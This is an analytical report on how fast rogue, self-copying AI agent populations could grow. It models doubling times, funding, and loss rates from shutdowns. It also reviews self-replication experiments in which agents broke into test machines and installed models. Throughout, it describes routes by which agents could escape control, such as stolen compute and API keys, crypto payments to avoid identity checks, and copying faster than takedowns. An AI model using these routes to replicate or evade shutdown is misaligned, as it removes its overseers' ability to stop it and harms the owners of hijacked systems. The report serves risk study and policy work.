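# How fast could populations of rogue AI agents grow? Limits from computing power, money, identity checks and shutdowns

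## What is a rogue AI agent population, and what does it need to grow?

A rogue AI agent population is a set of AI agents that run without anyone's authorisation and can add more agents to the set. How fast it could grow depends partly on how capable the software is. Growth is also limited because computers cost money to rent, accounts usually require a name, and companies cut off customers who cause trouble.

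In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code) combined with software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. A surrounding program, called the harness, translates the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A language model without this loop answers a question and stops, but the loop lets it work through a task of many steps, such as setting up another agent.

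An agent is rogue if neither its developer, nor its operator, nor the owner of the hardware has authorised it to run. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so it includes an agent that gets out of a badly configured test while still working on the task it was given. Techdirt, in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. That is a fair criticism of stories about machine rebellion, but it hardly applies to a definition based on missing authorisation.

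Agents released by criminals are hard to classify. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing self-copying agents and agents copying themselves on their own initiative. A criminal who releases such an agent is its operator, so on a strict reading the agent becomes rogue only when it keeps running outside the criminal's control. The limits on its growth are much the same whether or not it counts as rogue.

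*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration by an AI insider. Sourbut writes that break-ins and break-outs have happened, while full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical. A self-sustaining population needs something close to full escape, because a developer can shut down an agent that still runs on the developer's machines.

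### What counts as one more agent

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) measures population growth by counting active AI systems, or instances, because copied files and hijacked machines can accumulate without increasing the number of working agents. An instance consists of the model, memory, tools and computing power needed to set up further instances. A new system counts once it begins to take part in the population and can contribute to later attempts to add more. Copying a model, gaining access to a computer, or moving and restarting an agent does not by itself increase the count. A controller and its internal subagents count as one instance if they act as one system.

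Suppose an agent copies a model to fifty servers. Twelve of them have the hardware to run it, and nine of those end up with a working agent that has the means to set up others. The population has grown by nine, so a report of fifty infected servers would overstate the growth more than fivefold. Crawley and Tanaka took this way of counting partly from research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control), which distinguishes compromised machines from those that have actually joined the network, and partly from tests of whether a new copy can repeat the copying.

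Other definitions differ in what they count. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the term self-replication for an agent that deploys a complete working replica of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment. That excludes recruitment, where a running agent draws another running agent into its activity. Crawley and Tanaka include recruitment, citing the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents used a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal control of AI agents, is broader still and counts any further agent that an agent creates, including a subagent with a different function, as a "replicant" that must be registered. That makes sense for assigning liability, since a subagent can do damage too, but it would inflate a measure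 of growth, because one agent can start and discard many subagents during a single job.

Crawley and Tanaka's rule does not settle every case. The research group CleverHans describes an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) in which computers too weak to run a language model send their reasoning queries to a few hijacked machines with graphics processors. Two hundred machines that share four such processors could count as two hundred instances, four, or one, depending on how far they act as a single system. An outside observer may be unable to tell, so published counts of machines may not match the number of instances.

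### Carrying the model or borrowing it

Training a model produces a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, if that hardware is powerful enough. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and for large models it requires specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs).

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access. A customer's program sends text through an API (application programming interface) to the company's servers, which run the model and send back a reply. A secret key, which works like a password, ties each request to an account that the company can bill or close. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), gave the example of GLM-5.2,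 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which users can modify and run without a commercial provider.

A rogue agent could either carry its model's weights or depend on an API. A weight-carrying agent copies the weights along with itself, or downloads them again, and runs inference on hardware it can access. An API-dependent agent copies only its prompts and memory, and keeps sending requests to a company's model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on API-dependent agents, uses the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The Bau Lab, which ran OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, reports that these are plain text files and that the agent reads one of them, which describes its personality, values and style, at the start of every session.

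A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, twenty million times as much as those text files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, a megabyte of text takes about a second to upload and a terabyte takes more than nine days. An agent built on an open-weight model avoids most of this upload, since the new machine can download the weights from a public site. An agent built on a secret model faces a larger obstacle than the upload. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that it would have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware to run them.

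API-dependent agents are easy to copy, but they depend on the company that runs their model. Every turn of an agent's loop needs a reply from the model, so it passes through that company's servers. If the company learns to recognise the traffic, it can refuse, on the same day, all the instances that use its model, without first finding the small rented servers they run on around the world. Weight-carrying agents do not have this dependence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once they spread beyond the infrastructure they started on, "there is no single off switch".

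*Personality Self-Replicators* is cautious about how much protection the central cut-off gives, because an agent can switch to another company's model and can disguise its requests. The essay argued that few companies would need to coordinate, since only the most sophisticated models could then sustain a long-running agent. But Axios reported in June 2026 that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models on benchmarks for investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. These benchmarks do not show that a model can keep itself running for weeks, but they do suggest that the gap between the leading models and the rest, which the argument depends on, is closing.

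An API-dependent agent that loses its access might continue on downloaded weights, if it can find a GPU to run them on. In the *persona self replication experiment*, researchers had an agent's persona direct its own transfer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported that the copy was recognisable.

### What a new instance needs

Each new instance needs a model, hardware to run it on, money or a substitute for it, accounts with the companies whose services it uses, and time to set up. The scarcest of these limits how fast the population can grow. An agent with plenty of money gains little from it if no hosting company will open an account, and free software does not help an agent that has no processor.

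There are broadly three ways to get the hardware. The agent can rent it, steal it, or use someone else's access to a model.

Renting computers takes money and an account. Before opening an account, a company may have to establish who the customer is, or choose to do so, which is often called "know your customer" (KYC). Banks do this routinely, while cloud companies, which rent out computers by the hour, may or may not. An agent has no legal identity to present. Cryptocurrency gets round part of this problem because it lets people create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. But this only helps with holding and sending money, and the company that owns the computers can still ask for identification.

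Agents could avoid renting computing power by stealing it. Crawley and Tanaka see a precedent in cryptojacking, where hackers break into other people's computers and use them to produce cryptocurrency. In October 2026 Anthropic's red team, the staff who probe its systems for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, warned that agents might learn within months to spread across networks unaided. According to Infostart's *Vészjósló figyelemeztetés* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the warning, the team could imagine a simple system spreading slowly through poorly protected household devices, a more advanced one breaking into data centres, and others obtaining computing power by fraud. Infostart stresses that this is a forecast. The scenarios also differ a good deal in how much they would add to the population, since a hijacked television hardly adds another instance unless a more powerful computer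 does the inference for it.

In practice, using someone else's model access means using a stolen API key. The victim's account pays and the model runs on the model company's chips, so the agent needs neither a GPU nor its own money. But it is still API-dependent, and it loses that source of inference when the owner or the company cancels the key.

Legal controls would affect some of these routes much more than others. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes letting agents obtain computing power, payment and data only through regulated transactions with spending ceilings, which would limit what a self-copying agent could buy. The paper acknowledges that none of its mechanisms would stop an open-weight model from being copied onto hardware outside the system.

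### Four levels of self-sufficiency

A rogue population can grow by buying what it needs only if its agents can cover their own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels between today's assisted tools and an agent that maintains itself without people. For most of these levels, it identifies the point where someone can still stop the agent.

At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can easily stop the agent by ending the process or withdrawing the credentials.

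Level 2 begins when the agent controls funds of its own and reaches break-even, the point at which expected earnings cover running costs. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the costs over the same period are inference, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The agent still sits on one host or behind one account that is tied to an identity. If the host shuts it down, the money in its wallet does not help.

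At level 3, the agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume work there, so losing any one machine no longer ends it. The line of copies persists if new ones come online faster than hosts and others take them down.

At Level 4, the agent also adapts. It changes its strategies, tools and code as platforms change their rules, tests its own changes, and reverses those that fail. At this point its operation no longer depends on what its developer wants or on any single company.

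Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility, though they grant that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common these agents become but could not rule them out. They may well be right, but they concede a great deal about growth, which is a question of how common the agents become.

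Agents also need not reach the ladder's levels in order. The ladder puts earning before copying, which fits an agent that rents its machines, but an agent on stolen hardware could copy itself without ever breaking even. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a harmless case of copying at level 1, in which a user tells her agent to duplicate itself and it does so overnight on her own cloud account. It seems better to treat self-funding, copying and adaptation as separate abilities, which an agent may have in any combination. A self-sovereign agent is also not necessarily rogue. Someone may release a self-funding agent on purpose, with every bill paid, and it becomes rogue only if it keeps running after the last person entitled to authorise it has withdrawn or lost control.

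### Why the doubling time matters

The doubling time is how long the number of instances takes to double at the current rate of growth. It affects whether people have days or months to respond. Ten doublings turn ten instances into about ten thousand. If the population doubles every day, that takes ten days, and a hosting company that takes a week to handle an abuse complaint will face more than a hundred times as many instances by the end of that week. If it doubles every two weeks, the same growth takes twenty weeks, long enough for companies to compare notes and for investigators to trace payments. *Law at the Speed of AI* starts from the premise that agents replicate at machine speed, which leaves no time to decide each case, so the rules have to be in place beforehand. The premise is plainly true for copying a few text files, but much less obviously true for a complete instance, which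 also needs a processor, a source of funds and an account that stays open.

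## How is the doubling time calculated?

The doubling time depends on two daily rates. The addition rate is the average number of new instances each existing instance adds per day. The loss rate is the share of existing instances that disappear per day because a host shuts them down, an account expires or the money runs out. A population of 1,000 instances with an addition rate of 5% and a loss rate of 3% gains 50 instances in a day and loses 30, so it grows by 2%.

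The next day the same 2% applies to 1,020 instances, so the increase is slightly larger. Growth in proportion to current size is called exponential. OpenStax's *Population Growth and Regulation*, part of a biology textbook, gives the example of bacteria that divide about once an hour. A thousand of them in a large flask of nutrients become 2,000 after one hour and more than 16 billion after 24.

Write N for the number of instances, a for the addition rate and l for the loss rate. The population then changes at the rate

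dN/dt = (a − l) × N

and if both rates stay constant, its size after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((a − l)t)

where N(0) is the size at the start. The population has doubled when the exponential factor reaches 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / (a − l)

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the net daily growth rate, so a population growing 2% a day doubles in about 35 days. Dividing 70 by the daily percentage gives nearly the same answer. If losses exceed additions, the result is negative, and its absolute value is the number of days the population takes to halve.

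The doubling time depends only on the difference between the rates, but how easily someone can stop the growth also depends on their levels. A population that adds 12% and loses 10% a day also doubles in 35 days. If hosting companies became a tenth more effective at shutting instances down, its losses would rise to 11% and its doubling time to 69 days. For the population that adds 5% and loses 3% a day, the same improvement would raise losses only to 3.3% and the doubling time to 41 days.

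### A population that pays its way

For agents that rent their hardware out of their own earnings, the addition rate depends on how fast they can save. Each instance earns some amount per day and pays its daily costs, and the surplus can go towards new instances. A new instance also needs money in hand when it starts, to pay rent in advance and to survive a bad week. So

addition rate = (daily earnings − daily cost) / reserve that each new instance must hold

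Suppose that every instance needs one GPU, which rents for $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and that every new instance must hold 14 days' rent, or $672. These are round numbers (real rents depend on the chip and the provider), and they leave out every cost except the GPU. An instance that earns $60 a day has $12 left after rent, which is 1.8% of the $672 needed for a new instance. The population therefore grows by 1.8% a day and doubles in 39 days if it loses no instances. The table gives doubling times for two levels of earnings and three loss rates.

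| Daily earnings per instance | Daily surplus | Addition rate per day | Doubling time, no losses | Doubling time, 1% lost per day | Doubling time, 2% lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $12 | 1.8% | 39 days | 88 days | none: halves in about 320 days |
| $144 | $96 | 14.3% | 4.9 days | 5.2 days | 5.6 days |

Earnings in the lower row are 2.4 times as high as in the upper row, but the surplus is eight times as large, so growth without losses is eight times as fast. Close to break-even, small changes have large effects. A 10% rise in rent, which also raises the reserve, would lengthen the doubling time from 39 to 71 days in the upper row but only from 4.9 to 5.6 days in the lower one. Growth is therefore hard to estimate precisely for a population that barely covers its costs, since nobody is likely to know its earnings to within a few dollars a day.

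A smaller reserve shortens the doubling time. With seven days' rent instead of 14, the $60 population would double in 19 days. But an instance with a smaller reserve is more likely to run out of money, which raises the loss rate. Biology has a similar trade-off. According to OpenStax, dandelions produce many small offspring and give each little, while elephants have few and give each a lot.

The calculation also assumes that the reserve is lost when the instance is shut down, as it would be if the instance had paid the host in advance or kept the money in an account that someone froze. If the money is in a wallet that survives the shutdown, the population can use it to start a replacement and loses little more than the time needed to set one up. The 1% and 2% columns therefore tend to understate growth for agents whose savings survive a shutdown.

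Finally, these figures are averages, and a small population can die out by chance even if its expected growth rate is positive. If additions and losses occur at random at the rates for $60 of earnings and 1% losses, a population that starts with one instance has a 56% chance of eventually dying out (the loss rate divided by the addition rate). If it starts with ten instances, the chance is about 0.3%.

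### Shared and separate wallets

The 39-day figure assumes that instances pool their money. If 56 instances each have a surplus of $12 a day, together they collect $672 a day, which is enough to start a new instance every day, and each new instance begins to contribute straight away. If each instance keeps its own money instead, it has to save for 56 days to afford a copy, so the population takes 56 days to double. Growth is slower because the money in each wallet goes unused until it reaches $672.

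Very small populations gain little from pooling money. A lone instance still needs 56 days to make its first copy. Two instances that pool their money need 47 days to become four, and four need about 43 days to become eight. The doubling time falls gradually toward 39 days as the population grows.

Losses make the difference much larger. If 1% of instances disappear each day, only about 57% survive the 56 days they need to save up, and the savings of the rest are lost. A population with separate wallets would then need more than nine months to double, compared with 88 days for one that pools its surplus.

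But pooling also makes a population easier to stop. Qu and colleagues compare separate wallets with a single wallet that the developer sets up and shares with all the copies. The developer can hinder both operation and copying by withdrawing the funds from the shared wallet. They also describe a mix, in which each copy has a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that benefit the developer to appear first, which seems plausible for agents that someone releases for profit. But money that goes to the developer can't pay for copies, so if the developer took a quarter of the surplus, a doubling time of 39 days would become 52 days.

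### Covering costs and outpacing shutdowns

The levels of self-sufficiency that Qu and colleagues describe rest on two conditions: revenue must cover costs, and new instances must outpace shutdowns. They write the condition on shutdowns as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

which is the requirement that the addition rate exceed the loss rate.

A population can meet the revenue condition and still shrink. At earnings of exactly $48 a day, each instance in the example can pay its rent indefinitely but has nothing left for copies, and any losses at all reduce the population. To grow, each instance must earn its running costs plus its share of the cost of replacing lost instances:

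daily earnings > daily cost + loss rate × reserve

With losses of 2% a day, the replacement cost is 2% of $672, or $13.44, and the threshold is $61.44. The population that earns $60 falls $1.44 short. With losses of 10% a day, the threshold rises to $115.20. Shutdowns raise the earnings a population needs, even if hosts never find most of its instances.

A population could also grow for a while without income. With $67,200 in savings, it could start 100 instances. New instances would outnumber shutdowns at first, but rent would use up the savings after 14 days. An observer who saw only those first days might mistake this for self-sustaining growth.

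Qu and colleagues answer the objection that agents can't earn a steady living by arguing that agents only need to be profitable in a narrow field or during some periods. This is a good answer for survival, since a reserve can cover an instance's costs on days without income, but growth depends on average income. An instance that earns $144 on two days out of five and nothing on the others averages $57.60 a day. A population of such instances would take about 49 days to double, even though its income on good days matches that of a population that doubles in 4.9 days.

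### When agents cooperate

The calculation so far uses the same addition rate for ten instances as for ten thousand. Crawley and Tanaka also ask what happens if larger groups are better at obtaining resources for new instances, for example because they share what they learn about the security of other people's computers.

Their starting point is a population whose members work independently. During an interval of average length τ, each instance makes one attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ instances on average. Over the same interval a fraction μ of the existing instances disappears. This gives

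τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

which is the growth equation from above, with an addition rate of κq/τ and a loss rate of μ/τ. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and declines if q is smaller. Its size makes no difference, because a population ten times as large has ten times as many successes and also ten times as many losses.

In the cooperative version, all N instances work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with a probability p(N) that depends on how many they are. A success adds κ instances for every member of the group, as if it opened a gate through which each of them could set up new instances. The equation becomes

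τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

and the population grows when p(N) exceeds the critical probability p_crit = μ/κ.

To work out how p(N) rises with the size of the group, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths by some factor, so searching deeper becomes exponentially more expensive. They assume that every small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that have failed so far, and that the useful work of a group is proportional to its size. Together these assumptions give

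p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that someone has measured for a group of size N_ref, and β, which they call the collaboration gain, determines how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

The population shrinks below this size and grows above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

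In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. Growth would require a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The ratio in the brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463. A population of 500 copies of the same agent would therefore grow, even though every group the laboratory tested would shrink.

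The threshold is much larger than the tested group because each doubling of the group reduces the failure rate by only 2.4%. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% takes nearly five doublings.

The example fixes only the ratio of μ to κ, so the doubling time needs two more numbers. Suppose an attempt takes a day, 10% of instances disappear in that time, and a success adds one instance for every two members. A group of 16 would then halve in about 14 days. A population of 1,000 would grow by 1.1% a day, and at that rate the doubling time is 65 days. A population of 10,000 would grow by 4.1% a day, which gives a doubling time of 17 days. The doubling time therefore gets shorter as the population grows, unlike in exponential growth, where it stays the same.

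This acceleration is rather slow with the example's value of β. If every attempt succeeded, the population would grow by 40% a day, the fastest rate possible under these numbers, but even a 50% success rate would require more than 300 million agents. A population slightly above the critical size of 463 would therefore hardly grow at first.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not fit it to any real population of agents. It shows how a critical size could arise, but is not evidence that any existing population has one or is close to it. They assume unlimited resources, so a success adds the same number of instances per member whether the population is a hundred or a million. They also assume a constant loss rate.

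A constant loss rate is perhaps the more doubtful of these assumptions at moderate sizes, because a larger population gives investigators more traces to find and more reason to look. In the example, a population of 10,000 instances would stop growing if daily losses rose from 10% to a little over 14%. The paper acknowledges that losses could rise with detection and suggests letting μ vary with population size.

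There is little evidence about β. OpenAI published results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark that tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software vulnerability. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results and got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size is about 1,800 at the lower value and about 90 at the higher one. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check. The data can't support more than that, because each fit uses only three data points and writing an exploit is just one part of establishing a new instance.

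The critical size also changes if larger groups waste effort. Crawley and Tanaka find that it rises from 463 to 1,714 in one case where agents duplicate each other's searches, so useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents. If all the agents depend on a shared channel with limited capacity, the critical size is about 550 in their example, but no population grows unless β exceeds about 0.026. The lowest fitted value is just below this. If crowding reduces the group's total output, the population can grow only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 instances in their example.

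Experiments with large groups of agents have had mixed results. Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds* describes the Flag Game, an experiment from Tanaka's own research group in which each agent sees a small piece of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Accuracy began to fall above about 16 agents. But Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* cites the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on a famous mathematical problem, and argues that splitting up a task gets substantially more done in a given time, at least up to a point.

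The Flag Game is probably the less relevant comparison, because it requires a group to reach agreement, whereas a weakness in a computer system is useful to every agent once one of them has found and shared it. Naam makes a more general objection in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that the gains from parallel agents on harder problems often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. The model already assumes diminishing gains. But if the gains stopped before the success rate reached p_crit, there would be no critical size to cross, and adding agents would only produce a larger population that still shrinks.

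### Why growth levels off

The exponential formula describes growth only while resources are plentiful. Ten instances that doubled every 4.9 days would number ten billion in about five months, but they would run short of computers to rent long before then.

Biologists often describe the slowdown with the logistic equation. OpenStax writes it as

population growth = rN × (K − N)/K

where r is the growth rate without crowding and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can sustain. The fraction (K − N)/K is the share of the capacity that is still free. When the population is small, this is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N reaches K, growth stops. On a graph, the population follows an S-shaped curve.

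If the population that earns $144 a day and has no losses can obtain at most 10,000 GPUs, it grows at 99% of its full rate at 100 instances, half at 5,000 and a tenth at 9,000. Growing from 10 instances to 5,000 takes about 48 days, five days longer than it would without the ceiling. Growing from 5,000 to 9,000 takes another 15 days instead of four. Because the ceiling has little effect on the early doubling time, measurements of early growth are almost no help in predicting the population's final size.

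Steady losses make the population level off below its capacity. *AgentWorm*, a study of attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, uses a model of this kind, in which the share of compromised agents settles where new infections balance recoveries. *AgentWorm* (2026) counts agents that already exist and fall under an attacker's influence, but the same reasoning applies to new instances. If crowding slows additions while losses continue at a constant rate, the population settles at

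K × (1 − loss rate / addition rate)

With losses of 1% a day, the population that earns $144 would fill 93% of its capacity, while the one that earns $60 would fill only 44%. Shutdowns can therefore limit how large a slow-growing population becomes, even if they are too rare to stop it from growing.

The carrying capacity depends on whichever resource runs out first. If that is hardware, the capacity is the number of suitable machines the population can rent or take over. Accounts can also run out if each new instance needs one and every closed account uses up an identity the agents can't use again.

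Competition among agents for paid work limits their growth. Suppose that customers will spend at most $1 million a day on what the agents sell. Each instance can earn $144 a day until there are about 6,900 of them. Beyond that, they share the same total, and at about 20,800 instances each earns $48, which only just covers the rent, so growth stops. If 1% of instances are lost each day, growth stops earlier, at about 18,300, because each instance must earn $54.72 to cover both rent and replacements. This population would grow at full speed for longer than the logistic curve implies and then slow more abruptly.

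Code Red, a self-copying program that spread between web servers running Microsoft software in 2001, followed the logistic curve fairly closely. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted the curve to the connection attempts that one site received during the outbreak of 19 July (*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, 2002). In the early stages, each infected server found about 1.8 other vulnerable servers per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before the worm's own timer ended its spread at midnight, because the worm had already found most of the vulnerable servers.

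When Code Red became active again on 1 August, the rate was only about 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of about an hour. The program was the same, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that a little under 40% of the vulnerable servers remained. The worm chose its targets at random, so it took longer to find each vulnerable server when there were fewer of them. Owners who repaired their servers therefore slowed the worm as well as reducing the number of machines it could infect. Code Red needed neither money nor a GPU, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast AI agents could spread.

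Growing populations also often overshoot their carrying capacity before falling back, and the capacity itself changes over time, according to OpenStax. Among agents that cover their own costs, reserves could cause an overshoot by keeping instances running at a loss. If competition cut earnings to $40 a day, each instance would lose $8 a day, but a reserve of $672 would keep it running for another 84 days.

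## How long does it take an agent to set up a working copy?

An agent with free use of a suitable machine still needs time to set up a new instance on it, because it has to transfer a model, install software, start the model and check that it answers. If each instance makes one copy at a time, the population can't double in less time than one copy takes, however much money it has. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026 by the security research lab Palisade Research, reports tests in which agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy. Those agents also had to break into the new machine.

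### What Palisade tested

Most runs used two containers (isolated environments that behave like separate computers) on one GPU server. The agent ran in the first, and the second held a web application with one deliberate security flaw. The agent's instructions named the machine to attack but not the flaw. The agent had to find a way in, take full control, transfer a model's weights and a harness, and get the model running. A run succeeded if the model then answered requests.

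The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model. The Claude and GPT scores therefore measure how well those models can install another model.

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
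|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

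The models sometimes refused the task, calling it unauthorised access. Excluding these refusals makes sense when estimating how fast a population could grow once its agents are trying to copy themselves, but it overstates how often these models would comply if asked.

The Claude and GPT models rarely failed to break in. GPT-5 took full control of the target in 45 of 47 runs but never got a model running on it. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 runs and started the model in 26, but only six of those models answered. Opus 4.6, released three months later, took control in 35 runs, started the model in 34 and got answers in 29. Its improvement over Opus 4.5 was almost entirely in installing and starting the model. The targets were easy, though, and the models might have differed at the break-in as well if the targets had been harder. According to Palisade, runs that failed after the break-in typically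 did so because a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It set up four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent copied itself to the second machine, that copy set up the third, and the third set up the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, an average of about 54 minutes each.

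This figure leaves out the time a population would lose to failed attempts. If every hop had the 33% success rate from the single-copy test, only about one chain in 27 would complete three hops. On the other hand, only the newest copy attacked another machine, so three hops produced four instances. If every instance had kept copying and always succeeded, three rounds would have produced eight.

### From one copy to 13,000

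Palisade built a public simulator that extrapolates from these results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* (2026), the simulator combines the measured copying times and success rates, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours.

Growing from one instance to 13,000 in 12 hours takes about 13.7 doublings, so the implied doubling time is about 53 minutes.

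The measured values lead to the same figure. Suppose that an attempt takes 45 minutes, the middle of the range, and succeeds with probability p. Each round then multiplies the population by 1 + p, which gives

doubling time = attempt time × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

At a success rate of 81%, the population doubles every 53 minutes and reaches about 13,000 instances after twelve hours, or sixteen rounds. At 33%, it doubles about every 1 hour 48 minutes and reaches about 100 instances in the same time. At 19%, it doubles every three hours and reaches 16. At 6%, the rate for Opus 4, it doubles about every nine hours and is still below three after twelve hours.

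The number of replicas after twelve hours is much less certain than the doubling time. Opus 4.6 made only 36 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly lie between 65% and 90%. Across that range, the doubling time falls only from 62 to 49 minutes, but the number of replicas after twelve hours rises from about 3,000 to about 29,000.

A larger problem is that the 13,000 figure assumes every copy is as good at copying as Opus 4.6, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. If one Opus agent kept adding Qwen copies at its own success rate of 81%, and those copies succeeded 19% of the time, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. Even that may be too high. When Palisade had Qwen copies attack further machines with different flaws, they succeeded 9% of the time at the second hop and 6% at the third. To reach 13,000, the copies would need either Opus's weights or access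 to Opus through an API.

The Decoder reports that the researchers call the simulation an upper limit. The test machines had weak defences, and the agents knew which machines to attack. Real applications often sit behind firewalls and intrusion detection, and breaking into one would less often lead directly to control of the whole machine. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

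The assumption of unlimited targets is also strong. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 of them. This calculation does not estimate how many such machines an agent could take over.

### Earlier tests

A year earlier, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University had tested copying without the break-in, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They gave agents built on 32 models ten attempts each to set up a separate, working copy in a second container. Agents built on 11 of the models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of attempts. The instructions included the login details for the second container, but the agents still had to work out how their own software fitted together, and the researchers had deliberately left some required packages off the installation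 list.

Pan and colleagues' time limits give an upper bound on how long each successful copy took, which they did not report. They allowed two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones, mainly because transferring files takes time. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three of ten attempts, so even in 2024 a small model could copy itself in less than 40 minutes.

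Pan and colleagues argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had underestimated the risk of self-replication because their tests did not draw out what the models could do. The results from Pan and colleagues support this for installation, but provide little evidence about whether an agent could obtain a machine in the first place. The difference between the two tasks probably explains why Qwen2.5-32B reached 70% in the Fudan test while the newer and larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reached only 19% in Palisade's.

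The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, created a benchmark called RepliBench that divides self-replication into separate skills: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

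An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating itself. If it had to complete four stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

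Palisade's results suggest that installation has since become much less of an obstacle. Opus 4.6 got a working model onto 29 of the 35 machines it took over. But a run counted as a success as soon as the copy responded, so the experiment did not test whether copies could keep running for days on machines whose owners want to remove them.

### Copying without being told to

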